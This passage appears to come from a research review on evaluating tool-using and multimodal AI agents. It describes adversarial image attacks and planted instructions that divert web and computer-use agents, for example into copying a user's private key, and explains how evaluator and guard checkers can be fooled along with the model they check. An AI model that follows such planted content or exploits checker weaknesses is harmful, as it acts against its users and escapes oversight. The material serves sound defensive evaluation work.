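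The table lists the causes, with examples from the helmet system and their shares of the failures on three of the benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues report one combined figure for two of the six causes, unusable results and ignored results. The questions in FSC-147 are about the number of objects, those in EmbSpatial are about how objects are placed relative to each other, and those in MindCube are about a scene shown from a few partial views.

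| Main cause | Example | FSC-147 (%) | EmbSpatial (%) | MindCube (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool not called | The model counts by eye although it has a detector | 9 | 75 | 25 |
| Tool result wrong | The detector misses a worker | 89 | 3 | 3 |
| Tool result unusable or ignored | The model overrides a correct count | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Reasoning error | The model adds up correct labels wrongly | 2 | 18 | 70 |
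| Faulty question or reference answer | The official count is itself wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wrong tool results are the main cause of failure in counting tasks, particularly with crowded pictures, but cause few failures on the two spatial benchmarks. A failure rate averaged over all 22 benchmarks would hide this difference. The failure labels also predicted which repairs would work. On two benchmarks where most failures were labeled as needing better instructions, rewriting the instructions raised scores by 4.1 and 3.7 points, while new tools added 0.2 and 0.1. On two others where most failures were labeled as needing new tools, new tools added 8.2 and 4.5 points, while new instructions lowered scores slightly. These results support the labels more strongly than the agreement rate does, though they come from only four benchmarks. The inspection covered only failed runs, so it can't show how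 often the model succeeded despite a wrong tool result.

Fu and colleagues record what each stage of the robot system produces and attribute a failure to the first stage whose output the next can't reliably use, rather than judging the main cause. If the depth estimate is distorted and the object tracker then produces a useless path, the failure counts against depth estimation. By this rule, object tracking had a failure rate of 20.0%, depth estimation 12.9% and the correction of hand positions 6.7%. Video generation had no failures, but individual videos could still be bad. The system generates several videos for each move and a checker discards the impossible ones, so a failure counts against the generator only when the whole batch is bad. On a harder assembly task with irregular parts, only 17 of 64 single videos were physically feasible in one layout and 16 of 40 in another.

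Both methods give each failure a single cause, but a failure may have several. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026), which sorts the failures of text-only agents, applies its rules in a fixed order and notes that an earlier cause can hide a later one. In the robot's case, the tracker might have failed even with a perfect depth estimate. Fixing a component could therefore recover at most the share of failures blamed on it. Measuring what a component contributes requires changing its output and running the chain again.

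### Replacing the tool's results on purpose

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* on six open VLMs that can crop and enlarge parts of a photo. They distinguish three influences on a model's answer: the original photo, what the crop shows, and the tool call itself. Calling the tool can shift the answer whatever the crop shows, for example by making the model more confident in its first guess. Final accuracy combines all three influences, so the researchers intervene at three levels to separate them.

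The policy-level intervention compares each model with and without the tool, keeping the model's settings the same. Without the tool, the model gets a plain instruction to reason step by step, and the software ignores any tool calls it writes.

The trajectory-level intervention keeps the tool switched on and replaces every crop with one of the same shape from a random place in the same photo. The model receives each wrong crop as it works, so it can retry, stop or carry on. Wang and colleagues rejected the easier method of replaying recorded runs with the images swapped, because the model had written its reasoning in those runs after receiving the correct crops, and the text would have revealed what they showed.

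The step-level intervention replaces a single crop and measures how the model's preference among the answer options changes.

The table shows results for the first two interventions on V*, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in high-resolution photos. Each model could make at most 12 tool calls, and a run that used them all without giving an answer counted as wrong. For the three models that often ran out of calls, Wang and colleagues also ran a version that forced them to answer at the limit.

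| Model | No tool (%) | Real crops (%) | Random crops (%) | Random crops, answer forced (%) | Random-crop runs that hit the limit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.8 | – | 0 |
| Thyme | 80.2 | 83.2 | 82.2 | – | 0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.7 | – | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0 | 86.4 | 38.2 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2 | 91.1 | 30.4 | 73.0 | 59.2 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3 | 87.8 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 84.8 |

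DeepEyes calls its tool about once per question, but the result makes no meaningful difference to its accuracy. It scores 83.3% with no tool, and breaking the tool raised its score by half a point, which is one question out of 191. By the usual measure, it is therefore perfectly robust to a broken tool. Thyme makes only about one call for every ten questions, so wrong crops have little chance to affect it. A system can look robust to bad tools because it ignores them, so a score under corruption means little unless it is reported with the score without the tool.

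Mini-o3 does use its crops, which raise its score by 5.5 points on V* and 21.3 points on VisualProbe, another benchmark. With random crops, its V* score falls from 87.8% to 23.6%. Losing the tool's benefit would explain a fall to about 82.3%, its score without tools. The remaining 59 points are amplification. Mini-o3 often recognised in its written reasoning that the crop was not what it had asked for, but it then called the same tool again. The average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 9.1 per question, and most runs reached the limit without an answer.

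Forcing an answer at the tool-call limit recovers much of the loss for Qwen3-VL-8B, raising its score from 30.4% to 73.0%, but much less for Mini-o3, which reaches only 36.6%. Both still score lower than they do without tools, so the wrong crops did harm beyond using up the calls. Results were similar when Wang and colleagues repeated the random-crop test, with Mini-o3 scoring between 22.5% and 24.6% in three runs and Qwen3-VL-8B between 28.8% and 36.1%.

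The test is severe because every crop is wrong. Real tools fail only some of the time, so retrying makes sense. Mini-o3 might do well with a tool that fails once in twenty calls. Varying the share of wrong results would show at what failure rate retrying stops helping.

The type of fault also matters, and Qwen3-VL-8B's reaction to one type evidently doesn't reliably predict its reaction to another. When it received solid black images instead of random crops, its score fell only to 61.8%. In one example it treated the black image as a technical fault and answered from the original photo. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model can detect a broken result but that plausible ones fool it. That fits the black images, but the model scored only 28.8% when the tool returned random noise, which is not a plausible crop.

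The step-level intervention explains why DeepEyes lost nothing. At a given point in a run, Wang and colleagues insert the marker that opens an answer and read the probability that the model assigns to each option letter. They define the gap g as the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong option, so g runs from −1 to 1. They measure it before a tool call, after the call with the real crop, and after the same call with a random crop of the same shape. The Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) of call i is

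$$
\text{VEG}_i = \big(g_i^{\text{real}} - g_{i-1}\big) - \big(g_i^{\text{cf}} - g_{i-1}\big)
$$

Here $g_{i-1}$ is the gap before the call, and "cf" (counterfactual) marks the random crop. The first bracket is the total improvement after the real call, and the second is the improvement that appears even when the picture is irrelevant. Their difference is the part that depends on what the crop shows. Each value is an average over three random crops.

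For DeepEyes, the gap widens by 0.412 after a real call and by 0.359 after a call that returns an irrelevant crop. The crop's contents therefore account for only 0.053 of the increase, and 81% of the model's calls have a VEG within 0.01 of zero. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases are 0.200 after a real call and 0.001 after an irrelevant crop, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the crop's contents. For Mini-o3, they are 0.113 and 0.051, so the share that comes from the crop's contents is between those of the other two models.

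A model can have a low VEG without ignoring the crop, because even a good crop can't add much when the model is already nearly certain of the right answer. In 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls, the gap was above 0.95 before the tool ran. VEG averaged about zero in those calls and 0.55 in the others. Wang and colleagues therefore sort whole runs into groups and call a run "calibrated" if the model was not already certain, at least one crop helped, and the model stopped calling the tool once it had what it needed. Calibrated runs make up 7.9% of the total for DeepEyes, 20.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 45.0% for Mini-o3. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they account for all of the 6.9-point gain from using the tool.

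The policy-level and trajectory-level tests work on any system whose tool results the tester can replace. VEG also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial products don't reveal. The audit covers only cropping, but the same method could apply to other tools. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing a detector's box with a shifted or random one, and a text reader's output with text from another part of the image.

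### A detector that contradicts the photo

A detector's text reply can give the model false information, whereas a random crop is only unhelpful. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such replies with photos from Visual Genome, a public dataset in which people have marked the objects in each picture. They chose objects that were definitely present and replaced the detector's output with a text message to Qwen3-VL-30B, which reported either that the detector had found the object with high confidence or that it had found nothing. They then asked the model whether the object was visible and recorded the probability of "yes".

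| Instructions to the model | Message: object detected | Message: not detected |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.993 | 0.142 |
| Distrust tools that contradict the image | 0.991 | 0.461 |

One false line of text lowered the average probability to 0.142, although the object was in the photo. Telling the model to be sceptical recovered part of the loss, but the model still leaned towards "no".

Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since a detector that finds nothing is often right, but the appropriate amount depends on how often the detector misses things. Suppose the model is 95% sure from the photo alone that it shows a helmet, and the detector misses 5% of visible helmets but never reports one that isn't there. After "not detected", the model's confidence should drop to about 49%. A drop to 14% would be justified only if the detector missed fewer than 1% of visible helmets. The standard instructions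 therefore led the model to treat an unknown detector as almost infallible.

This looks far worse than the 13.9% of cases in which a wrong output overturned a right answer, but the two tests measure different things. In ordinary runs, many wrong outputs have little bearing on the question, whereas here the message contradicts the fact the question asks about. A missed worker in the helmet chain also affects the answer directly, because the count depends on the list of boxes.

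Liu and colleagues respond by limiting how many tool results reach the model. ToolGate is a small classifier that reads the text of the run so far and decides whether to carry out each proposed tool call. Trained on runs from the same benchmarks, it cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question, and average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.5%. Trained on other data, it cut calls by about as much and left accuracy almost unchanged. Because ToolGate decides before the tool runs, it can't recognise a wrong result and can only reduce the chances of receiving one. When Liu and colleagues asked the VLM itself to judge whether each call was worthwhile, it made 5.88 calls per question and its accuracy fell to 60.0%.

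## Tracing an attack through the components

The random-crop experiments replaced one tool result and measured the effect on the answer. Testers can trace a deliberate attack in the same way, by altering one input and checking at every later connection how often the attacker's content is still present. In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents*, Wu, Koh and colleagues (2024) attacked web agents through a single picture on a page. They added a general method called Agent Robustness Evaluation (ARE) in a revised version, *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

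### The agent as a graph

ARE represents the agent as a directed graph. Each node is a component, such as a captioner that describes pictures in words or the language model that chooses the next action. Each edge is an arrow for an output that one component passes to another. The graph also includes the website, because the agent reads from it and acts on it. Testers divide the website into a trusted part and an untrusted part that the attacker can change.

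Suppose the site manager asks a web agent to order red helmets from an online shop, and a seller of blue helmets has altered the photo of its own product. That photo is untrusted, while the manager's request and the rest of the shop are trusted. The captioner turns the photo into a caption, the language model uses the caption to choose a click, and the click goes back to the shop.

The adversarial influence of an edge measures how far the information on it serves the attacker's goal. The edge weight λ(e) is its expected value. If I(e) is the influence on edge e in one task, then

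$$
\lambda(e) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,I(e)\,]
$$

If testers score every output as either adversarial (1) or not (0), an edge's weight is the share of tasks in which the attacker's content appears on that edge. In the paper's example, 80% of the captions are adversarial and the language model follows half of them, so the edge leaving the captioner has a weight of 0.8 and the edge leaving the language model has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The weight of the last edge, from the agent to the website, is the attack success rate.

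Because the weights accumulate along the path, the ratio of a component's outgoing weight to its incoming weight, here 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, reflects that component's own resistance. The ratio is meaningful only if the attack has one route into the component. Many web agents receive both the caption and a screenshot that contains the altered photo, so a tester has to block one route and run the attack again to find out which one misled the language model.

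The tester must also decide what counts as adversarial at every edge. This is fairly easy for captions, since the attacker aims at a particular sentence and the tester can compare the caption with it. It would be harder for a detector's list of boxes, where one missing helmet might or might not help the attacker.

### Two hundred attacked web tasks

Wu and colleagues built their tests on VisualWebArena, a benchmark with working classified-ad, forum and shopping websites. They wrote 200 adversarial tasks by hand, each with a user's goal, a starting page, a picture that the attacker controls, and an attacker's goal. For each task, a program inspects the outcome, such as whether a certain product is in the cart, to check whether the agent reached the attacker's goal.

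The researchers' best agent could complete only 17% of VisualWebArena's ordinary tasks, so on a random sample many attacks would have failed because the agent got lost. The researchers therefore kept only tasks that this agent could complete, chose the picture to attack at random from those it had come across, and started each run on the page that contained it. Without an attack, the agent succeeded on 82% of the selected tasks. This selection separates the effect of the attack from the agent's ordinary mistakes, but the results describe only an agent that has already reached the attacked page, which would not always happen in normal use.

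The attacker may change one picture covering less than 5% of the page's pixels, shifting each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 256, a common limit in research on adversarial examples. The attacker doesn't know where on the page the picture will appear or which number the agent will use for a given button, so the attack has broader goals than causing a specific click. In "illusioning", the attacker makes the agent misperceive something on the page, such as the colour of a helmet. In "goal misdirection", the attacker makes the agent do something unrelated to the user's request, such as posting a comment.

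Two attacks serve these goals. The captioner attack uses the internals of LLaVA, the open model that wrote the agent's captions, to find a change to the image that makes LLaVA produce a chosen sentence. The CLIP attack, which needs no captioner, searches for a change using four public CLIP encoders at once and relies on it transferring to the closed model, as perturbations computed on shared encoders often do.

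### From the picture to the action

With GPT-4o as the language model, the captioner attack produced adversarial captions in 92% of tasks, and the agent reached the attacker's goal in 31%. GPT-4o therefore acted on about a third of the false captions. The attack almost always succeeded against the captioner, which a test of the whole agent alone would not have shown, but testing only the captioner would have overstated the danger about threefold.

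The 31% figure averages over very different goals. In the 2024 version of the experiment, the captioner attack succeeded in 48% of illusioning tasks with GPT-4o but only 11% of misdirection tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the low misdirection rate may come from OpenAI's "instruction hierarchy", training that makes a model give less priority to instructions from less trusted sources. That training would help little against a caption that describes a blue helmet as red, which contains no instruction.

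The weights indicate that the captioner is the weak component, and the 2024 experiments tested the effects of removing or replacing it. The table covers illusioning attacks.

| Source of captions | Attack | GPT-4V, benign success (%) | GPT-4V, attack success (%) | GPT-4o, benign success (%) | GPT-4o, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Captioner | 82 | 75 | 74 | 48 |
| None | CLIP | 60 | 21 | 73 | 18 |
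| The model itself | Captioner | 77 | 5 | 74 | 5 |
| The model itself | CLIP | 77 | 43 | 74 | 34 |

The captioner raised benign success by 22 points for GPT-4V but by only one point for GPT-4o, so it exposed GPT-4o to attack with almost no benefit. Letting the model write its own captions nearly eliminated the captioner attack, but the CLIP attack then succeeded about twice as often as it did against an agent without captions. This is probably because the model sees a picture by itself when captioning it, while in a screenshot the picture is small and surrounded by other evidence. In an artificial test, the CLIP attack's success rate ranged from 13% for a small picture with informative text nearby to 55% for a larger one without such text.

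GPT-4V followed the false captions even though it mostly perceived the images correctly. When shown the pictures from the captioner attack, it described 95% of them accurately and never produced the attacker's sentence. The VLM that was given a false detector report similarly relied on the text over the photo.

### Adding a component that checks the work

Developers often add a checker to raise an agent's success on ordinary tasks. In a Reflexion agent, an evaluator assesses each finished attempt. If it marks the attempt as failed, the agent writes a note on what went wrong and tries again. A tree-search agent tries several actions, scores the resulting pages with a value function, and continues from the highest-scoring one. Wu and colleagues added each kind of checker to the GPT-4o agent and measured the captioner attack's success when the checker was clean and when it was also attacked.

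| GPT-4o agent | What the attacker reaches | Attack success (%) | Tasks out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | Language model | 31 | 62 |
| Evaluator | Language model | 25 | 50 |
| Evaluator | Language model and evaluator | 36 | 72 |
| Evaluator | Evaluator only | 8 | 16 |
| Value function | Language model | 26 | 52 |
| Value function | Language model and value function | 38 | 76 |
| Value function | Value function only | 8 | 16 |

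A clean checker helped a little, cutting the attacker's successes by 10 or 12 tasks. An attacked checker left the agent worse off than it was with no checker.

A checker that could only veto actions would never raise the attack success rate, since at worst it would let everything through. These checkers also decide what the agent does next. An attacked evaluator can accept the attempts that served the attacker and send back the honest ones, which gives the attack another try. As a rough model, suppose an attempt falls to the attacker with probability a, the evaluator wrongly rejects a share q of the honest attempts, and the agent then retries once with the same odds. The attack succeeds with probability

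$$
a + (1-a)\,q\,a
$$

With a = 0.31, the evaluator would have to reject only about 23% of honest attempts to bring the total to 0.36. The 8% figure is consistent with this explanation. A misled checker was sometimes enough to push the agent towards the attacker's goal, even when the language model's own input was clean.

In the graph, the checker adds a second path from the untrusted image to the agent's actions. A developer who adds a checker for reliability therefore also adds an edge that needs a weight.

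### Why the checker fails together with the model

The case for a checker usually rests on multiplying two failure rates. If an attack fools the model in 31% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of bad actions, only 3.1% of attacks should get past both. But as with the steps of a chain, the checker's rate has to be measured on the cases where the model has already failed, and there it can be far above 10%. In the helmet order, the caption describes the blue helmet as red, so the language model, asked for a red helmet, puts it in the cart. An evaluator that reads the same caption judges the order correct. Checkers often share input with the model they check. The verifiers that *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes for VisualWebArena receive the agent's screenshots and actions, so anything hidden in a screenshot reaches them too.

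Checkers also tend to share mistakes when nobody attacks them. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares three leading models from different companies as judges. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of items, they would both be wrong on 0.64% of items if their errors were independent, but on about 4.8% if the correlation were 0.56.

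Adding more judges recovers little. When k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges they are worth:

$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}
$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and this would almost never happen if their errors were independent. The evidence is mixed on whether using a checker from another company helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer, while the comparison of three leading judges found about the same correlation within and between companies. Both papers measured models on ordinary questions. An attack on a shared input would probably raise the correlation,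 because it gives every model the same false evidence.

In *Hierarchical Attacks for Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied attacks on a system where a master agent directs six specialists with 13 tools, including object detection and image segmentation. More than half of the successful attacks led several agents to the same wrong conclusion, so a vote among them would have confirmed the error.

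Some designs keep the attacker's content away from the checker. In *PlanGuard* (2026), a separate planner receives only the user's request and the list of tools, and works out which actions the request needs. The system then compares the agent's actions with the planned ones. The planner never receives the web page, so the page cannot influence it, but the planner also cannot use the page to check the agent's choices. For the helmet order, the system could flag an unexpected payment or message, but it would miss an item of the wrong colour, because the manager wanted an item added to the cart and only the picture shows that the colour is wrong.

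Other checkers read the attacked content but treat it as evidence to inspect. *ActGuard* (2026) encloses the suspicious text as quoted data, apart from the checker's own instructions. Adding text that ordered the checker to approve caused no systematic loss of security with any of three checker models. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) trains a guard model for web agents. Planting an instruction to report "negative" at the start or end of a malicious page did not reduce detection, and in some cases improved it. These results suggest that a checker can read attacked content without failing. However, they only cover attacks in which the planted text gives orders, and a fixed sentence is a much weaker attack than one tuned against the checker. A guard looking for instructions would find none in a false caption.

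Wu and colleagues recommend checking components against each other, since it is harder to fool several unrelated ones at once. In their data, GPT-4V's accurate descriptions would have exposed most captions from the captioner attack. But under the CLIP attack, GPT-4V's own descriptions matched the attacker's text for 58% of the pictures, so comparing a caption with GPT-4V's description could miss the change. They also propose giving low priority to text from components that are easy to attack. Paraphrasing can break jailbreaks that depend on exact wording, but a false statement about a product usually keeps its meaning when reworded. Paraphrasing lowered the attack's success only from 31% to 27.5%, a difference of seven tasks.

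### How firm the numbers are

A difference of 5 or 7 points on 200 tasks could easily be chance. If two success rates p₁ and p₂ come from independent runs of n tasks each, the standard error of their difference is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}
$$

The standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points both for 31% against 36% and for 31% against 38%. The gaps are therefore about 1 and 1.5 standard errors, and researchers usually want at least 2. Detecting a true 5-point gap reliably would take roughly 1,400 independent tasks per agent.

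The gap between a clean and an attacked checker is larger, at 11 points for the evaluator and 12 for the value function, or about 2.4 and 2.6 standard errors. So the evidence is fairly good that attacking the checker matters, but weak that an agent with an attacked checker does worse than one with no checker.

This calculation may be too strict, because every agent faced the same tasks. The net change from 62 to 72 successes would be strong evidence if the attacker had gained ten tasks and lost none, but weak evidence if the attacker had gained forty and lost thirty. Telling these cases apart requires the results for each task, preferably over several runs, because the agents' behaviour varied between runs even with the models' temperature set to zero.

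An edge weight also depends on the attack the tester uses. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, ran an adapted version of the captioner attack in VisualWebArena's shop. Their agents used a different VLM, CogVLM, and a different captioner, and an attack counted only if the browser carried out the attacker's click. The adapted attack succeeded in 8.9% and 9.3% of 540 tasks on two versions of the agent, while their own attack, with the same pixel budget, succeeded in 96.2% and 95.8%. Their attack simulates many arrangements of the page and targets only the words in the model's reply that determine the click.

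Han and colleagues' attacker knows the VLM's internals and the agent's code, while Wu and colleagues' attacker knew only the captioner's internals, so both figures can be correct for their own threat models. But a weight of 0.09 on the final edge would have made these agents look safe, and the better attack raised it to 0.96. Like robust accuracy, a measured edge weight depends on how thoroughly the evaluators searched for attacks, and the true weight under the same threat model may be higher.

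The ratio between two weights is even harder to interpret. An attacker might write less extreme captions that succeed less often at the captioner but persuade the language model more often. GPT-4o's ratio of one third therefore applies to one set of captions, and a different set could raise or lower it.

The language models also date from 2024 (GPT-4o is the May version), so the absolute rates are weak evidence about agents in use at the end of 2026.

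### Whether later work repeats the result

Chu cites the paper's highest attack success rate, 67%, and concludes that adding reasoning steps made agents less robust in the configurations tested. Chu is summarizing the same experiment, so this adds no independent evidence.

Newer experiments gave different results. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Across six attacks and four newer models, adding a reflection step lowered the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 81.7%. Each model's score came from only 30 trials, so a 6.7-point change is two trials. GPT-5.5 improved by 6.7 points in the reported run, but by an average of only 0.8 points over four runs, with a standard deviation of 5. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved consistently, by 8.3 points on average.

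In Zhou and colleagues' multi-agent system, reflection helped more. An attack that inserted misleading steps into the agents' reasoning succeeded 78.3% of the time when the agents alternated between reasoning and acting, and 61.7% when they also reflected. Both figures are for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

These findings are more consistent with the ARE experiment than they seem. A clean evaluator lowered attack success there too, from 31% to 25%. Attack success rose only when the attack also reached the evaluator, and neither newer comparison tested an attack aimed at the reflection step. The reflection step in COPEX also works differently, because the model reviews its own progress before each action and no separate evaluator decides whether to start again. The claim that an agent does worse with an attacked evaluator than with none is still based on the original 200 tasks.

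There is better evidence for the broader idea that vulnerability depends on which component the attacker reaches. In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested text-only systems in which a planner divides up the work and an executor carries it out. They inserted malicious instructions at five places, combined 84 user tasks with the attacks, and ran each configuration three times. Attacks on the planner succeeded more often than attacks on the executor. Attacks also succeeded more often on systems that performed better on ordinary tasks, perhaps partly because a more capable agent is also better at carrying out the attacker's task.

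### The same pattern in malware detection

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) is from outside vision and language, but it measures the difference between component tests and system tests in more detail. Its detector has three stages, ordered by how much computation they need. The first stage compares a file with signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware. If none match, a model examines the file without running it. In the last stage, an emulator runs the file and another model judges its behaviour. The study compared 37 configurations and attacked them with altered versions of 700 malware samples, under four assumptions about what the attacker knew.

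Ponte and colleagues argue that testing a component alone can make the system look weaker than it is, because an earlier stage may remove an attack before it reaches that component. It can also make the system look stronger than it is, because the attacker only needs the samples that get past every stage.

The signatures correctly decided only about 13% of ordinary test files, but in the most robust configuration they stopped about 75% of the files altered by an attacker. That share fell to about 25% once the attacker knew the signatures and avoided triggering them. The signatures were the same in both attacks, so a single robustness score for them would have been wrong for at least one.

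The configuration that was fastest to train also had a weakness that did not show up in its ordinary accuracy. It caught about 96% of ordinary malware with about 1% false alarms. But its second stage settled every file it was confident about and sent only uncertain ones to the emulator, so an attacker could beat the whole system by getting the second stage to confidently rate a file harmless. The third stage had learned from only 3,373 behaviour reports, compared with 67,611 in the full set, and stopped almost none of the attacks that got past the first two stages.

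The malware results probably understate the danger. Ponte and colleagues computed their attacks against the early stages, not against the behavioural stage or the complete detector. Searching against the whole system would have meant running the emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file, at every step.

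## From a changed output to a changed outcome

The weight on the last edge of an agent's graph depends on what the tester accepts as success. Suppose the site manager's agent opens a web page with an altered picture, and the attacker wants the agent to delete the folder of inspection photos. If the model writes the delete command in its reply, the parser may turn the reply into keystrokes or discard it because the format is wrong. The keystrokes may reach the command line, or land in another window and do nothing. A tester could call the attack successful once the command appears in the text, once the parser accepts it, or only once the folder is gone.

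### The same 600 attacks, counted three ways

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted success at all three points. The study attacked, with a single 700 by 500 pixel picture on a web page, agents that operate a computer from screenshots. A search altered the picture until the agent's model tended to respond with a chosen terminal command. The picture contained no readable instruction, and each pixel value could change by at most about 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit of 8/255.

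Each case combined an attacker's goal, a page type and an ordinary task. The 15 goals covered copying private data, altering files, and deleting or disabling something. One goal, for example, was to copy the user's private login key into a folder that the attacker uses. The two page types were a software project page and a technical blog. The four tasks were harmless, such as recording the computer's Python version in a file. This gives 15 × 2 × 4 = 120 cases per agent and 600 for the five agents. The researchers ran every case on their own pages and isolated machines.

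Success at the text stage meant that the model's reply contained the whole command. At the action stage, the parser had to accept the reply as the intended sequence of opening a terminal and entering the command. At the environment stage, a program inspected the machine afterwards, for instance to see whether the copied key existed. The attack passed the text stage in 507 cases (84.5%), the action stage in 282 (47.0%) and the environment stage in 122 (20.3%). The shares that survived each step were

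$$
\frac{282}{507}\approx 56\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{122}{282}\approx 43\%
$$

The table gives the three success rates for each agent, named after its model, and the survival shares calculated from the counts.

| Agent's model | Text (%) | Action (%) | Environment (%) | Text to action (%) | Action to environment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 25 | 0 |
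| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 75 | 84 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 60 | 50 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 | 63 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 | 61 | 33 |

UI-TARS is the most vulnerable of the five agents by the text-stage rate and the safest by the environment-stage rate. Two testers who ran the same attacks but used different rates would therefore give opposite advice to a developer choosing between UI-TARS and Qwen3.5-4B. The overall rate of 20.3% also describes none of the agents well, because Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successes and the other four agents average 11.5%.

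The agents also failed in different ways. Aguvis often produced explanations or broken fragments of commands. EvoCUA kept inspecting the page without acting, and UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated the same action. The two Qwen models sometimes went back to the user's task.

The parser causes only part of the drop from text to action. Liu and colleagues describe cases in which the model wrote the command when tested on stored screenshots but produced only a stray click in the live run. A browser redraws, crops and compresses the picture, which can spoil a finely tuned pattern. The 56% therefore includes both replies that the parser rejected and pictures whose pattern no longer worked.

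### What the controls rule out

To test whether any unusual picture on a page could confuse an agent, Liu and colleagues used harmless crops of ordinary screenshots in place of the attack image. The crops never triggered the attacker's command, and the agents showed no new type of failure in their ordinary work. Pictures of random noise did not reliably trigger the command either.

They also moved the optimised picture around a three-by-three grid centred on the position used in training. The model wrote the command in 11 of 12 attempts at the trained position and in 0 of 96 at the other eight. The effect therefore comes from a learned pattern that has to be in an exact place. This supports the claim that the attack is real but limits its scope, since a banner or a resized window would move the picture. An attacker can train for such changes. The web attack by Han and colleagues, which simulated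 many page layouts, lost only 1.6 to 4.8 points on unseen layouts for three of four kinds of website, and 5.2 to 8.1 points for the fourth.

Several features of the experiment limit what the rates mean. The researchers optimised each picture on the same model they attacked, so the results describe an attacker with full access to the model. All four ordinary tasks already required a terminal, which probably made the attacker's command easier to carry out than it would be for an agent booking a flight. Each case ran only once. Even if UI-TARS's 120 cases were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%.

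The measured success rate of an attack also depends on how repeated runs are counted. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones et al., 2025) ran each of its 864 test cases three times and counted an attack as successful if any run succeeded. The attack success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41.4% under this rule, and 30.5% when at least two of the three runs had to succeed. The any-run rule suits cases where an attacker can try repeatedly, while the two-run rule is closer to the risk of a single visit.

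### Low ability can look like robustness

UI-TARS's zero may be weak evidence that it resists attacks. Liao and colleagues left that model out of their experiments because it struggled with basic tasks such as opening files. On *OpenComputer* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 desktop tasks, EvoCUA-8B completed 10.9% and Qwen3.5-9B 7.8%, compared with 68.3% for GPT-5.4. Agents that fail about nine in ten ordinary tasks will also fail many of the tasks an attacker sets them.

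In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) planted instructions in forum posts and software issue pages, where any user can write, and ran 84 attacks on each agent. Depending on the agent and its set-up, the attacks diverted it from the user's task in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. They call this gap "security through incompetence". OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures. It also did best in the tests without attacks, though it completed only 21% of those tasks.

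Two of the systems they tested never achieved the attacker's goal, but they differed in how often the planted text diverted them and how many of the users' tasks they completed, which a table of final attack success rates would not show. GPT-4o-mini with a set of browser tools was diverted in 53.6% of cases and completed only 29.8% of the users' tasks, which were deliberately easy. GPT-4o with a warning in its instructions was diverted in 16.7% of cases and completed 86.9% of the tasks.

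A tester can separate ability from resistance by splitting the final rate into conditional steps:

$$
P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{reach}) \times P(\text{follow}\mid\text{reach}) \times P(\text{finish}\mid\text{follow})
$$

"Reach" means the agent gets to the planted text, "follow" means it starts the attacker's task, and "finish" means it completes that task. Liao and colleagues published enough detail to calculate all three. They ran agents from the start of 50 tasks and sorted the outcomes by hand. The table regroups their counts for four Claude agents from Anthropic, in order of release.

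| Agent | Reached the planted text | Followed it | Finished the attacker's task | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 35 (91%) | 25 of 32 (78%) | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 39 of 50 | 30 of 39 (77%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 of 46 | 39 of 44 (89%) | 38 of 39 (97%) | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 of 50 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 25 (100%) | 50 |

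Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.6 have the same final rate for different reasons. Sonnet 3.7 followed the planted text almost every time it reached it, and attacks failed mostly because it got lost or made mistakes on the attacker's task. Opus 4.6 never got lost and finished everything it started, but in half the runs it recognised the text as an attack and ignored it. If Sonnet 3.7 had navigated and completed tasks as reliably as Opus 4.6 while remaining as easy to mislead, its attack success rate would have been 91%. Opus 4.5 was close to this case, since it was much more capable than Sonnet 3.7 and about as likely to follow the text.

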